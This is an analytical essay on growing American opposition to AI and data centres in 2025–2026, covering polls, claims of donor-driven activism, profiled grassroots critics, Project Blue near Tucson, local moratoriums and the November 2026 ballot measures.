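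Amodei has an obvious interest in this explanation, but polling on technology companies supports part of it. Krugman notes that in 2015, 71% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that these companies had a positive effect on the country, while 17% said the effect was negative. That goodwill had disappeared by 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Krugman attributes the change partly to the harm people associate with social media and partly to technology products getting worse as companies try to extract more money from them. AI companies, some of which also run social networks, inherited the bad reputation.

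Old distrust cannot be the whole cause, because it already existed in 2022 and the big jump in concern about AI in Pew's polls came in 2023. It also does not clear Amodei of responsibility, since a company that warns of terrible harm from a technology and then sells it gives people a new reason for suspicion. Sun reports that some opponents see Amodei as two-faced for publicly worrying about workers while profiting from their replacement.

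Krugman puts more weight than Amodei does on who owns the technology. He argues that Americans already believe wealth and political power are too concentrated, and that they associate AI with the billionaires promoting it and expect it to make those billionaires richer. Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running the best models takes so much computing equipment, but he denies that only one or two companies will survive.

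Lack of choice may add to the resentment. Krugman points to employers who require staff to use AI and to Google, which put AI in its search engine without a simple way to turn it off. The technology journalist Nilay Patel, whom Willison also quotes, thinks the industry misunderstands what people want. In his view, executives with "software brain" see every activity as something to automate, while most people have never cared much for automation, even at home. Either account would help explain why people so often dislike AI and still use it.

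### The claim that activists created the anger

Some people in and around the industry think campaigners against catastrophic AI risks have frightened the public. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, blamed a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, 2025). Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do the most good. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, likewise said that respected people with a "doomer narrative" had done a lot of damage (Wilkins, *Tech CEOs Confused by Why Everybody Hates AI So Much*).

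The donations are real, but they show only that the groups had money to spend on persuasion. As evidence that the money had an effect, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that comparison to isolate the influence of a few charities. Matthew Adelstein, a student and blogger who defends effective altruism, made a stronger objection. He told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction these donors fear. Polling supports his point, since people who oppose a local data centre mostly mention electricity and water.

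Sacks's argument also overlooks how much of the alarming talk came from AI companies themselves. Even OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who dismisses "doomers" as having a dark view of humanity, told the San Francisco Standard that extreme predictions at both ends had failed to come true. He also said the industry needed to do "a much better job" of explaining why AI would be good for people and their families.

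### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The public seems to distrust both cheerful and gloomy AI executives, though it should trust the cheerful ones more if frightening forecasts were the main cause of the hostility. In an August 2026 poll reported by Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of respondents did not trust Amodei to expand the use of AI responsibly, and the same was true of Huang, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. This fits a general distrust of technology billionaires better than a reaction to particular messages, although many respondents may know little about what each man has said.

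In September, an Anthropic employee's warning that AI could end humanity drew 142 million views on X alone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Yet in the AP-NORC poll two weeks later, the share of Americans who thought AI was developing too quickly was almost the same as in Pew's February survey. People may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer about speed, but if such warnings had a large effect on opinion, the poll ought to have shown some change. The earlier jump in concern, between 2022 and 2023, is harder to interpret because ChatGPT and the first widely publicised extinction warnings arrived within months of each other.

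An experiment could be more decisive. Researchers could randomly assign people to see a warning about extinction, a forecast of job losses, a story about AI billionaires or an account of a medical advance, then measure their trust in AI companies some weeks later. To test Frey's theory, they could follow workers over several years and see whether opinions worsen most among those whose own pay or job prospects suffer. If a company cured a major disease with AI, Amodei's explanation implies that trust would recover, while Sun's implies that many opponents would be unmoved unless the company also shared the profits and gave the public more control.

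### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's industrial policy paper, published in early April, went some way towards sharing profits. It proposed a public wealth fund through which all Americans would own part of AI's growth, along with stronger safety nets and continuous measurement of AI's effects on work. Sun called the paper surprisingly progressive, noting that it also criticised the concentration of wealth in firms like OpenAI and raised the possibility of higher corporate taxes and a 32-hour working week.

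These were suggestions for governments, and the paper did not commit OpenAI to paying for them. The New Republic contrasted them with the company's lobbying. In April OpenAI was supporting Senate Bill 3444 in Illinois, which would have shielded it from liability for large-scale harms caused by its models. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI's president was also helping to fund opposition to state AI laws. A company can consistently favour both a wealth fund and limits on liability, but someone who already suspects OpenAI will notice that the fund depends on future legislation, while the Illinois bill offered the company immediate protection.

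Platformer reported that by the middle of the year the large AI companies were funding a new $500 million programme to test wage insurance and other ideas of this kind for helping people through the disruption. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when somebody who loses a job has to take a worse-paid one. Meanwhile AI had begun to raise prices even for people who lived far from a data centre. The construction boom was using most of the supply of memory chips, and Apple had raised the prices of some laptops and tablets by as much as 25%. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's combined effects on prices were large enough to add to headline inflation.

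Microsoft's promises were more concrete. Its Community-First AI Infrastructure initiative, announced in January, committed the company to subsidising electricity rates and minimising water use where it builds data centres. The New Republic complained that the plan had no independent means of holding Microsoft to its word. Residents can't tell from their electricity bills how much of an increase comes from a nearby data centre or how much the company has offset.

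Virginia has made part of such a commitment compulsory. From January 2027, very large electricity customers there must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generating capacity, even if they use less, according to the American Action Forum. The rule is meant to stop other customers from paying for equipment built for data centres that then need less power than planned. It does not cap household bills, and the think tank expects the state's main utility, Dominion Energy, to struggle to meet the new demand without significant increases.

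## The grassroots critics in the New York Times report

Mickle's April report for the New York Times is about people who first turned against AI for reasons other than their electricity bills. A pastor in Texas heard about a damaged marriage, two musicians in Idaho discovered that AI had used copyrighted music to make songs, and a farming couple in Indiana learned that a data centre was coming within 300 yards of their home. Mickle presents them as recruits to a national movement that ranges from Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster and former Trump adviser, to Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont.

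### Austin and Boise

Michael Grayston, 42, is an evangelical pastor at LifeFamily Church in Austin. He heard that a friend's relationship with an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or lover, had nearly destroyed a marriage. He first hosted an hour-long discussion at the church with the leader of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a local nonprofit that educates people about AI. Persuaded that the technology had a dark side, he spoke at other churches and helped draft teaching materials for faith leaders. He also wrote an opinion piece, published on 31 March on a religious news site run by the conservative outlet RealClearPolitics.

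Grayston told the Times that he wanted "common-sense regulation" and was not trying to get rid of AI. Mickle names no bill that Grayston supports and reports no change in the law. Even without legislation, a pastor's congregation may use companion chatbots less if it takes his warning seriously.

Jack Gardner, 30, plays bass in the Boise rock band Animus Gem. He and his wife Cathryn, who teaches band at an elementary school, objected to AI systems that had learned from copyrighted music and could produce a song instantly. They started a local affiliate of PauseAI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of advanced AI. By late April, the affiliate had 10 volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition to slow AI.

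PauseAI US offers people like the Gardners weekly volunteer work. It trains local leaders to run events, collect signatures and arrange meetings between voters and their representatives. In a recruitment notice, it estimated the work at five to ten hours a week. Its main demand is an international treaty against building smarter-than-human AI until somebody knows how to make it safe. It also wants federal and state safeguards, and regards strong regulation without a pause as a lesser success.

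That programme has little to do with the complaint that brought the Gardners in. A treaty against smarter-than-human AI would not stop today's song generators. A law that made AI companies pay musicians for their recordings would help the couple's friends in the Boise music venues, but the companies could keep building more capable systems. The Gardners may well want both. Still, their case shows how a grievance can change when people take it to an existing organisation, which supplies a petition and a plan but also has its own aims.

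### The lawsuit and the election in Wolcott

Bart and Amy Snyder farm near Wolcott, an Indiana town of 952 people. They said they did not know what a data centre was until they discovered officials had approved one beside their property. Nargi (2026), in *This Land Is Their Land*, reported that Bart Snyder, 59, was suing the town's commissioner and the members of its redevelopment committee for approving the rezoning of land from farming to industry for a 330-acre facility. All the defendants had signed non-disclosure agreements. Amazon was scouting the site, according to Nargi.

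Snyder worried mainly about water. He had learned that the data centre would use more than four million gallons a day, and he feared it would turn the pond where he fishes for largemouth bass into a crater. He grows crops and keeps 30 beef calves, which together drink about 450 gallons a day. He also worried about fire, because data centres store large amounts of diesel for emergency generators and Wolcott has a volunteer fire department.

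Estimates of the water use vary widely. Four million gallons a day is about 1.5 billion a year, more than 180 times the annual figure of 8 million that Nargi gives as a starting point for very large data centres. Sites that cool their computers by evaporating water can need millions of gallons a day, so the higher figure is possible for some designs. But Data Center Map's *Wolcott Data Center Campus* describes a 322-acre project, probably the same one, with a sealed, dry-cooled system. Its developer, Blue Ladder Development, says it would need no wells and use about as much water as an ordinary office building.

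If that is right, the pond is in little danger. But Snyder has reason to want more than the developer's word, because the officials who approved the rezoning had agreed to keep quiet about the project.

Besides suing, Snyder paid for a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported the data centre. White County, Indiana, held its Republican primary on 5 May, eight days after the Times report. The county's *Election Summary Report* (2026) shows three contested races for commission and council. Jim Bolen beat Michael Smolek for commissioner with 63% of the vote. Craig Stevenson beat James Annis for one council seat with 65%, and Judy Feldbusch beat Raymond Kramer for another with 53%.

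The Times did not name the Snyders' targets, and the county's results do not identify incumbents, so the totals do not show whether the campaign unseated anyone. But they suggest why one family's money could matter. Feldbusch won by 49 votes out of 871, and no Democrat had filed for that seat or for commissioner.

Some local rules had already become stricter. In November 2025 the council of Chalmers, another town in White County, adopted an amendment to the county's data-centre standards. The Town of Chalmers' *Ordinance 2025 18 Amendment to White County Ordinance A86* (2025) lists larger distances from property lines, screening, lighting requirements and property-value guarantees among the changes. These address several common complaints about data centres, but the summary does not mention water. New standards also may not apply to a site that officials have already rezoned.

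The Snyders were still suing in late April. Much of the litigation over data centres elsewhere was also unresolved in August, when Arnold & Porter's *Fast Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026) surveyed it. Data Center Map's latest entry for the Wolcott campus, dated July, still lists it as planned. The couple's position has become common in Indiana, where more than half the counties now restrict data centres, according to Cassel's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026).

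### What the coalition wants

The Snyders call themselves "hard-core Republicans" and support Trump, but they said the best thing to come out of the fight was the relationships they had built with people of other political views. "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces," Bart Snyder told the Times. Similar alliances have formed elsewhere. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes how nearly 200 Virginian activists from both parties gathered to oppose data centres and the rapid development of AI.

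The national figures and organisations want a wider range of things, and would need different people to grant them.

| Critic | Demand | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Bart and Amy Snyder | No data centre beside their farm | A court or local officials |
| Michael Grayston | "Common-sense" regulation | Legislators |
| PauseAI US | A treaty against smarter-than-human AI, and domestic safeguards | National governments, Congress and the states |
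| Bernie Sanders | A moratorium on data centres and a full debate about AI | Congress |
| Steve Bannon and Humans First | Government approval of the most powerful models before release | President Trump |

Goldberg (2026) reports in *Why College Grads Are Booing Their Commencement Speakers* that Sanders has called for a moratorium, as have Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left and the politician James Fishback on the right.

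These critics agree most that somebody outside the companies should have a say before it is too late to refuse. Sanders complained to the Times that Congress had barely discussed a technology that would affect everybody in the country. Bannon objected in January to a lack of clarity, transparency and accountability. The Snyders' story illustrates both complaints, since the couple found out about the data centre only after it was approved.

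A remedy that satisfies some of these critics often fails to satisfy others. A moratorium on data centres would suit the Snyders, but it would do nothing about the companion chatbots already on people's phones. A developer could satisfy the Snyders by building in another county, but that would not help Sanders or PauseAI. Requiring approval for powerful models would let companies keep developing them as long as the government was content with the results, whereas PauseAI wants that work to stop. It may also be hard to persuade people who want an "America First" policy to support a treaty, because it would require the United States to accept limits alongside rivals such as China.

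The Trump administration has addressed some of these groups' concerns without slowing the industry down. Its policy framework, issued in March, calls on AI services to protect children, and a presidential proclamation said that technology companies must pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure for their data centres. A White House spokesman told the Times that the policy was still to "sustain American A.I. dominance". These measures might satisfy parents and people worried about electricity bills, but they would not satisfy the Snyders or PauseAI, because data centres would still be built and the models would still improve.

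In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Schneier argues that a division between populists and defenders of established institutions explains the politics of AI better than a division between parties. In his view, Trump gave up part of his populist appeal when he sided with technology companies over consumer protections, and resistance was emerging locally. The argument fits Wolcott well, where Trump voters are fighting the kind of project his administration encourages. It explains less well what happened when populists from both sides tried to share an organisation.

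### The failed alliance inside Humans First

In March dozens of New Yorkers met in a church hall under the name Humans First. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that one organiser, Jeremy Ornstein, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group that opposed Trump. Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon, represented Trump's supporters. The meeting was meant to show that AI was too important for party politics.

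Exactly a month later, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy". Its new leader, Amy Kremer, came from the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years, and had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. She called the joint effort a great idea that was never going to work. "The left and the right operate in completely different ways," she told the newspaper, and said that even their vocabulary differed.

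KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, carried a CNN report of a speech in which the speaker, apparently the same Allen, told several hundred parishioners at a Baptist church that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a "religion of AI". A climate activist may resent technology billionaires just as much and still reject that argument. In Virginia and Wolcott, people could oppose the same building for different reasons, but a national organisation has to state its reasons publicly.

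Kremer's own reasons are closer to Grayston's. She told the Washington Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children, or helping adults to commit crimes or take their own lives. She also cited the "monster of social media" when she spoke to the Times. Parents had new reason to link AI with social media. In March a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube responsible for an addictive product that had harmed a young user, and another in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young people from sexual predators.

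On 18 May Humans First published the letter asking Trump to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. More than 60 of his supporters signed it, including Bannon. The request was more specific than anything the Times reported from Grayston, and it went directly to Trump, who could grant it.

### Who pays, and whether the movement is manufactured

Critics suspect that Humans First is an "astroturf" group, one that looks like a grassroots campaign but serves rich backers. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The early funding came from Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances and which has long supported effective altruism. Jordan Schachtel, publisher of The Dossier, wrote that an authentic movement cannot change its ideology, "but you can change the wrapper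 on a product", and argued that somebody had packaged a programme of regulation for conservatives.

Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given money to the Center for AI Safety for several years and that Humans First had separated from it before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. Her answer addresses the group's current finances but does not rebut the account of its origins. The rapid change from a joint campaign to a conservative one is consistent with Schachtel's suspicion, but a sincere organiser might also make that change after a failed experiment.

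The other two organisations in the Times report have similar connections. Mickle writes that PauseAI receives some funding from effective altruists and that the Alliance for Secure AI Action receives donations from people with ties to the movement. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, has also funded some of the established groups that newcomers encounter. Neither newspaper says how much any of these three organisations received.

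The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, calculated a much larger sum, $5.9 billion spent by effective altruists in six years. The Washington Examiner introduced it as money for shaping the debate about AI, but by the newspaper's own account it includes left-of-centre political causes and other nonprofit grants. So the total doesn't measure what donors spent on opposition to AI, let alone on local groups.

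PauseAI, at least, is fairly open about where it looks for money and volunteers. *Local Group Leader*, a notice on an effective altruism website, advertises for people to run its American groups, and PauseAI US has asked for donations on the effective altruism movement's public forum. In a later appeal, PauseAI described building a social movement against dangerous AI as "badly neglected". Every fundraiser has a reason to say their cause is neglected, but I doubt that an organisation that has to argue for this kind of work has plenty of money for it. Someone who signs a petition at a concert in Boise may know none of this, and it is fair to complain about that lack of disclosure.

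The order of events in the three cases is better evidence that donors did not manufacture the movement. Grayston had heard about the marriage before he met the Alliance's leader, and the Gardners were upset about music before they founded their group. Money may have shaped what they did next, most visibly in Boise, where a copyright complaint that donors did not create turned into a petition to slow AI.

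The charge fits the Snyders least. Bart Snyder sued and funded the election campaign himself, and neither Mickle nor Nargi connects the couple with a national AI group. Indiana also had local campaigners to learn from. Wendy Reigel, who defeated a data centre 300 feet from her house in Chesterton, now helps other communities organise, and the Citizens Action Coalition, an environmental nonprofit, tracks more than 40 data centres in the state.

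Sandy Bahr, who directs the Sierra Club's Grand Canyon chapter, told the Times that she had been called many things in her career but that "doomers is a new one". Environmentalists had been fighting over water and land long before ChatGPT existed. By April, the AI industry had put hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections.

The evidence suggests that donors have funded some of the organisations and influenced their demands, but that the anger and most of the local fights over data centres began without the donors.

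### How many people belong to it

PauseAI's local groups provide the clearest count of organised opposition to AI itself. Mickle reports 30 active groups, up from five, but dates the starting figure to 2025 and the expansion to "last year", which is also 2025. The undated recruitment notice gives 20 cities. The number of groups has probably grown, but the exact pace is uncertain. Cathryn Gardner said that it had "really felt like exponential growth". A sixfold increase would feel that way to those involved, but it is easy to achieve from a base of five.

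The groups are small. If all 30 PauseAI groups had as many active volunteers as the one in Boise, PauseAI would have about 300 nationwide. Some city groups are surely larger, and PauseAI notes that most of its national organisations depend on volunteers. Even several times that number would be tiny compared with the half of American adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. Humans First drew dozens of people to its March meeting, and 60-odd political allies signed its letter, though the signatures show its connections rather than the size of its membership.

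Local opposition to data centres involves far more people, as the restrictions in Indiana suggest, but many of them don't object to AI itself. The "growing national movement" in the Times includes both people who sign a petition about a data centre and people who want a treaty against smarter-than-human machines. Counting them together exaggerates how many people would turn out for any one demand.

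The three portraits show how people with no political experience get involved, though not how common such people are. Each person began with a particular injury or threat and acted through something close at hand, such as a church, a music scene or a county election. Most of the leaders they might follow, including Kremer, Ornstein, Bannon and Sanders, had spent years in politics before they took up AI.

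The Times's choice of people to profile also makes the movement look more conservative than the public it draws on. Austin is a liberal city, but Texas, Idaho and Indiana all voted for Trump in 2024, and the only people whose party the Times gives are the Snyders, who are Republicans. Trump voters who turn against a favoured industry make a better story than Democrats who do, but in polls Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are.

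## How opposition stops data centres and reaches elections

A company that wants to build a data centre needs land, permission to use it for industry and a large supply of electricity. It usually has to get these from different public bodies, so residents have several chances to stop it, but a refusal from one body doesn't bind the others. In August 2025 opponents of Project Blue, a $3.6 billion development outside Tucson, Arizona, won a unanimous city council vote, but the developer is still building it.

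### Project Blue, from secret talks to construction

The developer, Beale Infrastructure, began with talks under non-disclosure agreements. The City of Tucson's public information page, *Project Blue*, gives the usual reasons. Companies don't want competitors to learn their plans, and a government that refuses to sign may lose the investment. The city manager conceded on the page that the agreements had left a "communication void". At this stage the landowner can end the project by refusing to sell, but residents can't fight a plan they don't know about, as the Snyders found in Indiana.

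Pima County owned the proposed site near Tucson. On 17 June 2025 its supervisors voted 3–2 to sell Beale the 290 acres near the county fairgrounds, appraised at $20.8 million, according to AZPM's *Pima County approves $3.6 billion data center project near fairgrounds* (2025). They also approved zoning that allows data centres there. KGUN 9 reported that the public learned how much water the project would use only after this vote, when the city put its estimates online.

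Beale wanted Tucson to annex the land so that the project could buy city water, which gave the city council a say. The city estimated that the finished main site would need 400 to 600 megawatts of electricity, roughly a fifth of the local utility's own capacity. It would also use 870 acre-feet of water a year, or about 283 million gallons. A second site would bring the total to 1,910 acre-feet, about 6% of the city's reclaimed water supply, most of which is treated sewage. Beale offered to pay for more than $100 million of new water infrastructure and to replace every gallon it used.

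The city held public meetings in July and early August. A hearing lets residents show elected officials how many of them are angry, though residents have no veto. On 6 August the council rejected the project in front of a crowd whose signs included "Greedy Goblins" and "Amazon Doesn't Care About Our Desert". The Arizona Daily Star reported that the data centres would have been the largest single customer of both the power company and the city's water service.

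The council could refuse Beale the city's water, but it had no power over the county's zoning. Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025) describes how Beale switched to a closed-loop air cooling system and continued under the county's jurisdiction. Lee Ziesche of the No Desert Data Center Coalition argued that the county could still back out, because the sale contract required annexation. Beale waived that condition, telling the county that it existed to protect the buyer and that only Beale could waive it. Ziesche accepted that the company would probably sue if the county refused to complete the sale, but thought the fight would be worth it. Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue secures Pima County approval in narrow board vote* reported that the supervisors instead approved a binding agreement with Beale by 3 votes to 2. They did vote in September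 to change county policy on non-disclosure agreements and environmental reviews, according to AZ Luminaria (2025).

Project Blue also needed electricity, and on 3 December the state's utility regulator, the Arizona Corporation Commission (2025), voted 4 to 1 to approve its contract with Tucson Electric Power. The contract provides 286 megawatts by 2028, enough for about 64,000 homes at the Arizona Capitol Times's (2025) figure of 225 homes per megawatt. Rejecting the contract might not have stopped the project. Commissioners in the majority said the data centre would then have joined the grid under the existing rate for heavy users. One of them, Rene Lopez, said, "We don't get to say what they build" (AZ Luminaria, 2025).

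Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, has appealed against that decision. Her office says the commission had no authority to let a utility and a data-centre operator agree their own rates out of public view. She is asking a court to send the contract back to the commission so that it can remove the disputed provision. Even if she wins, the data centre could get its power on other terms.

By October 2026 construction equipment was on the site. Beale says it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028, as Kunichoff reported in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (2026). The company that owns the wells has permits to pump 96 acre-feet of groundwater a year, about a ninth of the original estimate for the main site. If the permits reflect what the finished site will need, the opposition greatly reduced the project's water use. But air cooling usually takes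 more electricity than evaporating water, and the city has probably lost most of the $97 million in tax revenue that it expected over ten years if the site were inside its limits.

### Lawsuits, recalls and moratoriums

Residents who oppose a data centre their council has approved can sue to overturn the decision or vote out the officials who made it. In Festus, a Missouri city of 12,000 people, they did both. The council approved an agreement for a $6 billion data centre on 30 March 2026. About a week later, voters removed all four incumbents who were running, who made up half the council, according to KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026). KBIA (2026) reported that two days after the election, a local group and four property owners sued to undo the rezoning and the city's contract with the developer, CRG.

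Replacing half the council did not give opponents control of it. Residents petitioned to recall the mayor and three of the remaining councilmen, but in June the council voted 4–3 against holding the recall elections (Carbery, *Festus City Council derails recalls*). On 31 August, a judge dismissed a case about the recalls (Carbery, *Festus council recall suit dismissed*). The suit over the rezoning continues, and a hearing due on 10 December could settle it without a trial (Carbery, *Data center summary judgment hearing set*). By June, CRG still had not submitted any plans (Carbery, *No plans yet submitted for proposed Festus data center project*), which may reflect hesitation or just how long such projects take.

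Developers also sue, and sometimes win. In November a judge threw out some of the renewable-energy requirements on a $3.1 billion data centre in St. Louis at the request of its developer, TerraWatt (Mansouri, 2026, *Judge throws out some renewable energy requirements for Midtown St. Louis*). A court can remove conditions that a city set when approving a data centre and still let the project go ahead.

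A moratorium is a temporary halt to new approvals, normally meant to give officials time to write permanent rules. Many lapse once those rules exist, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. A developer with a valid permit may have a legal right to build that a later moratorium can't take away. In California, the developer of what would be the state's largest data centre is suing Imperial County, arguing that an emergency halt requires a current and immediate threat to health, safety or welfare, and that local opposition is not such a threat. At a hearing in July, the court pressed the county to say what irreparable harm it was trying to prevent.

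Local governments have also halted renewable energy and battery storage projects, and *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveys these moratoriums together with those on data centres. Some of the towns that pause data centres may object to any large industrial development nearby. According to the survey, state legislatures are considering both laws to override local moratoriums and laws to permit them.

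Maine came close to adopting the first statewide pause. On 14 April 2026, its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped permits for data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat then running for the US Senate, vetoed it ten days later. Nearly all Democratic legislators had backed the bill, but it fell well short of the two-thirds support needed to override a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

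Mills supported a moratorium in principle. She said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project, a $550 million data centre at a closed paper mill in Jay, according to the Maine governor's office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base. Local officials wanted the data centre, and its developers planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical connections. Mills promised a council to study data centres and signed a separate bill barring them from the state's business tax incentives. New York later became the first state to impose a moratorium, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

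### How many bans, and how much investment

Local bans on data centres in the US have clearly increased rapidly, but 54 is a safer figure than the widely repeated 69 for places that were blocking construction in May 2026. The figure of 69 comes from the US Data Center Moratorium Tracker, run by a company called Interconnected Capital, and appears in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US*. The article itself lists only 50 active bans and four permanent ones, which makes 54. It also gives a total of 78, up from eight a year earlier, which apparently includes proposals and expired bans.

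The number kept rising, and by August more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Its count includes rules that limit data centres without stopping them. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In Georgia alone, almost 40 local governments had approved some kind of moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Counts made in different months by different people are hard to compare, because a national tracker may miss small counties or include a ban that has lapsed.

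Nearly all estimates of the investment affected come from Data Center Watch, which calculated that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between late March and June 2025, more than in all previous quarters since 2023 combined. According to S&P Global, that total covered 20 projects, an average of almost $5 billion each, so a few very large proposals could have driven the increase. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives at least $156 billion for all of 2025, counting only projects whose value was public. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 alone was more than $130 billion, across at least 75 projects. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 that quarter.

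These totals are much better evidence that opposition is spreading than of how much construction it has prevented. They combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, and a developer may build a delayed project later or move a cancelled one elsewhere. The values are mostly what developers say they intend to spend over many years. When a delay might have had several causes, the researchers have to decide whether local opposition was responsible. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a consulting firm that helps clients assess the political risks to large data centres, so it has a commercial interest in the subject seeming important.

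Project Blue shows how easily people can mistake a delay for a victory. In an interview published in March 2026, the progressive media executive Faiz Shakir listed Tucson among communities that "have said no" (Flanders, *The Data Center Revolt*, 2026). By then the state regulator had approved the project's power contract.

### Residents' claims and the case for building

Residents reasonably worry about their electricity bills, but they often cite numbers that exaggerate the problem. Tom's Hardware wrote that data centres had raised wholesale power prices by "up to 267%" in five years. That figure is for the worst-affected places and, like the projections for Virginia, covers wholesale prices, not household bills. The Virginia auditors' warning about future costs is the better reason for concern.

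Whether that warning applies to Tucson depends on how much new generating capacity the utility has to build and who pays if the data centre uses less power than planned. The city argued that a large new customer would lower other customers' bills by sharing the utility's fixed costs. The contract includes minimum payments regardless of use and a fee for ending it early, which should protect households if Beale's plans shrink. The protection is less clear if demand outgrows supply and the utility has to buy expensive power.

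The evidence on water depends even more on the project. New Lines Magazine reported that Utah's 35 existing data centres use a fraction of a percent of the state's water and that fears about them are largely overblown. It made an exception for Stratos, a proposed 9-gigawatt development with more than 30 times Project Blue's contracted capacity. To judge whether their wells are at risk, residents first need to know how a data centre will be cooled, and they can't find out while the details are confidential.

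*Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, describes how supporters of data centres promise economic growth, jobs and a larger tax base. The jobs argument is weak once construction ends. An economic study for the first phase of Project Blue predicted 3,000 construction jobs but only 180 permanent ones, with an average salary of $64,000. That is one permanent job for every $20 million invested. The Jay project promised a better ratio, about one for every $5.5 million, in a town that had lost its main employer.

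The tax argument is stronger. The same study, which the city, the county and the local chamber of commerce commissioned, predicted $250 million in tax for the city, county and state over ten years. That averages $25 million a year, more than twice the combined pay of the 180 permanent workers, and the development needs few public services. The City of St. Louis expected its new data centre to bring it $27.4 million in tax in the first year. It also needed to repair an ageing public water system, and the data centre, as a large new customer, would pay some of the cost.

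How much a community gains from a data centre depends on the tax breaks it gives away. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research by the nonprofit Good Jobs First that puts the projected cost of Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres at close to $3.3 billion. But a source quoted by S&P Global warned that broad moratoriums push developers towards places with more predictable rules. Somebody who lives beside a proposed site may want developers to go elsewhere, but a county that wants the revenue on better terms would achieve more by bargaining.

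### The votes of 2026

Residents increasingly bypassed their councils and put the question to a vote. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure requiring public approval of special tax districts worth more than $10 million, which cities use to support developments such as data centres. A local group had petitioned to put it on the ballot, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Voters in Monterey Park, California, went further and permanently banned data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). MultiState found that Maine's veto encouraged campaigners elsewhere to seek public votes too.

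On 3 November CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. According to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026), five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. The opponents' only loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

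Not all of the 40 results stop construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, wrote that everywhere except Harwood, voters either banned data centres or halted all planned ones. But some of the questions in Illinois and New Jersey were advisory, so officials can ignore the answers. A Wisconsin measure only requires voter approval for developments costing more than $450 million. Trackers can count these different measures together because they sort every result into two categories. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), for example, classes each possible outcome as "Restrict" or "Allow", whether or not it is binding.

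The 40 victories in 41 votes also don't show how American towns in general would vote. Mahoney notes that citizens' petitions started more than half of the measures, and people usually organise petitions where residents are already upset. Still, 77% of voters across all the measures rejected data-centre development, more than the 65% of adults who told Quinnipiac in March that they would oppose a data centre in their community. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres. That poll is a better guide to opinion across the state than the ballot results, because it did not depend on where campaigners had gathered signatures.

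### Whether AI decided any other races

Several winning candidates had campaigned against data centres. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who defeated Senator Jon Husted in Ohio, had called him "the face of data centers". In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's tax exemption. Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Texans also elected their first Democratic agriculture commissioner in 40 years, a vocal supporter of communities fighting data centres. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented politicians who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

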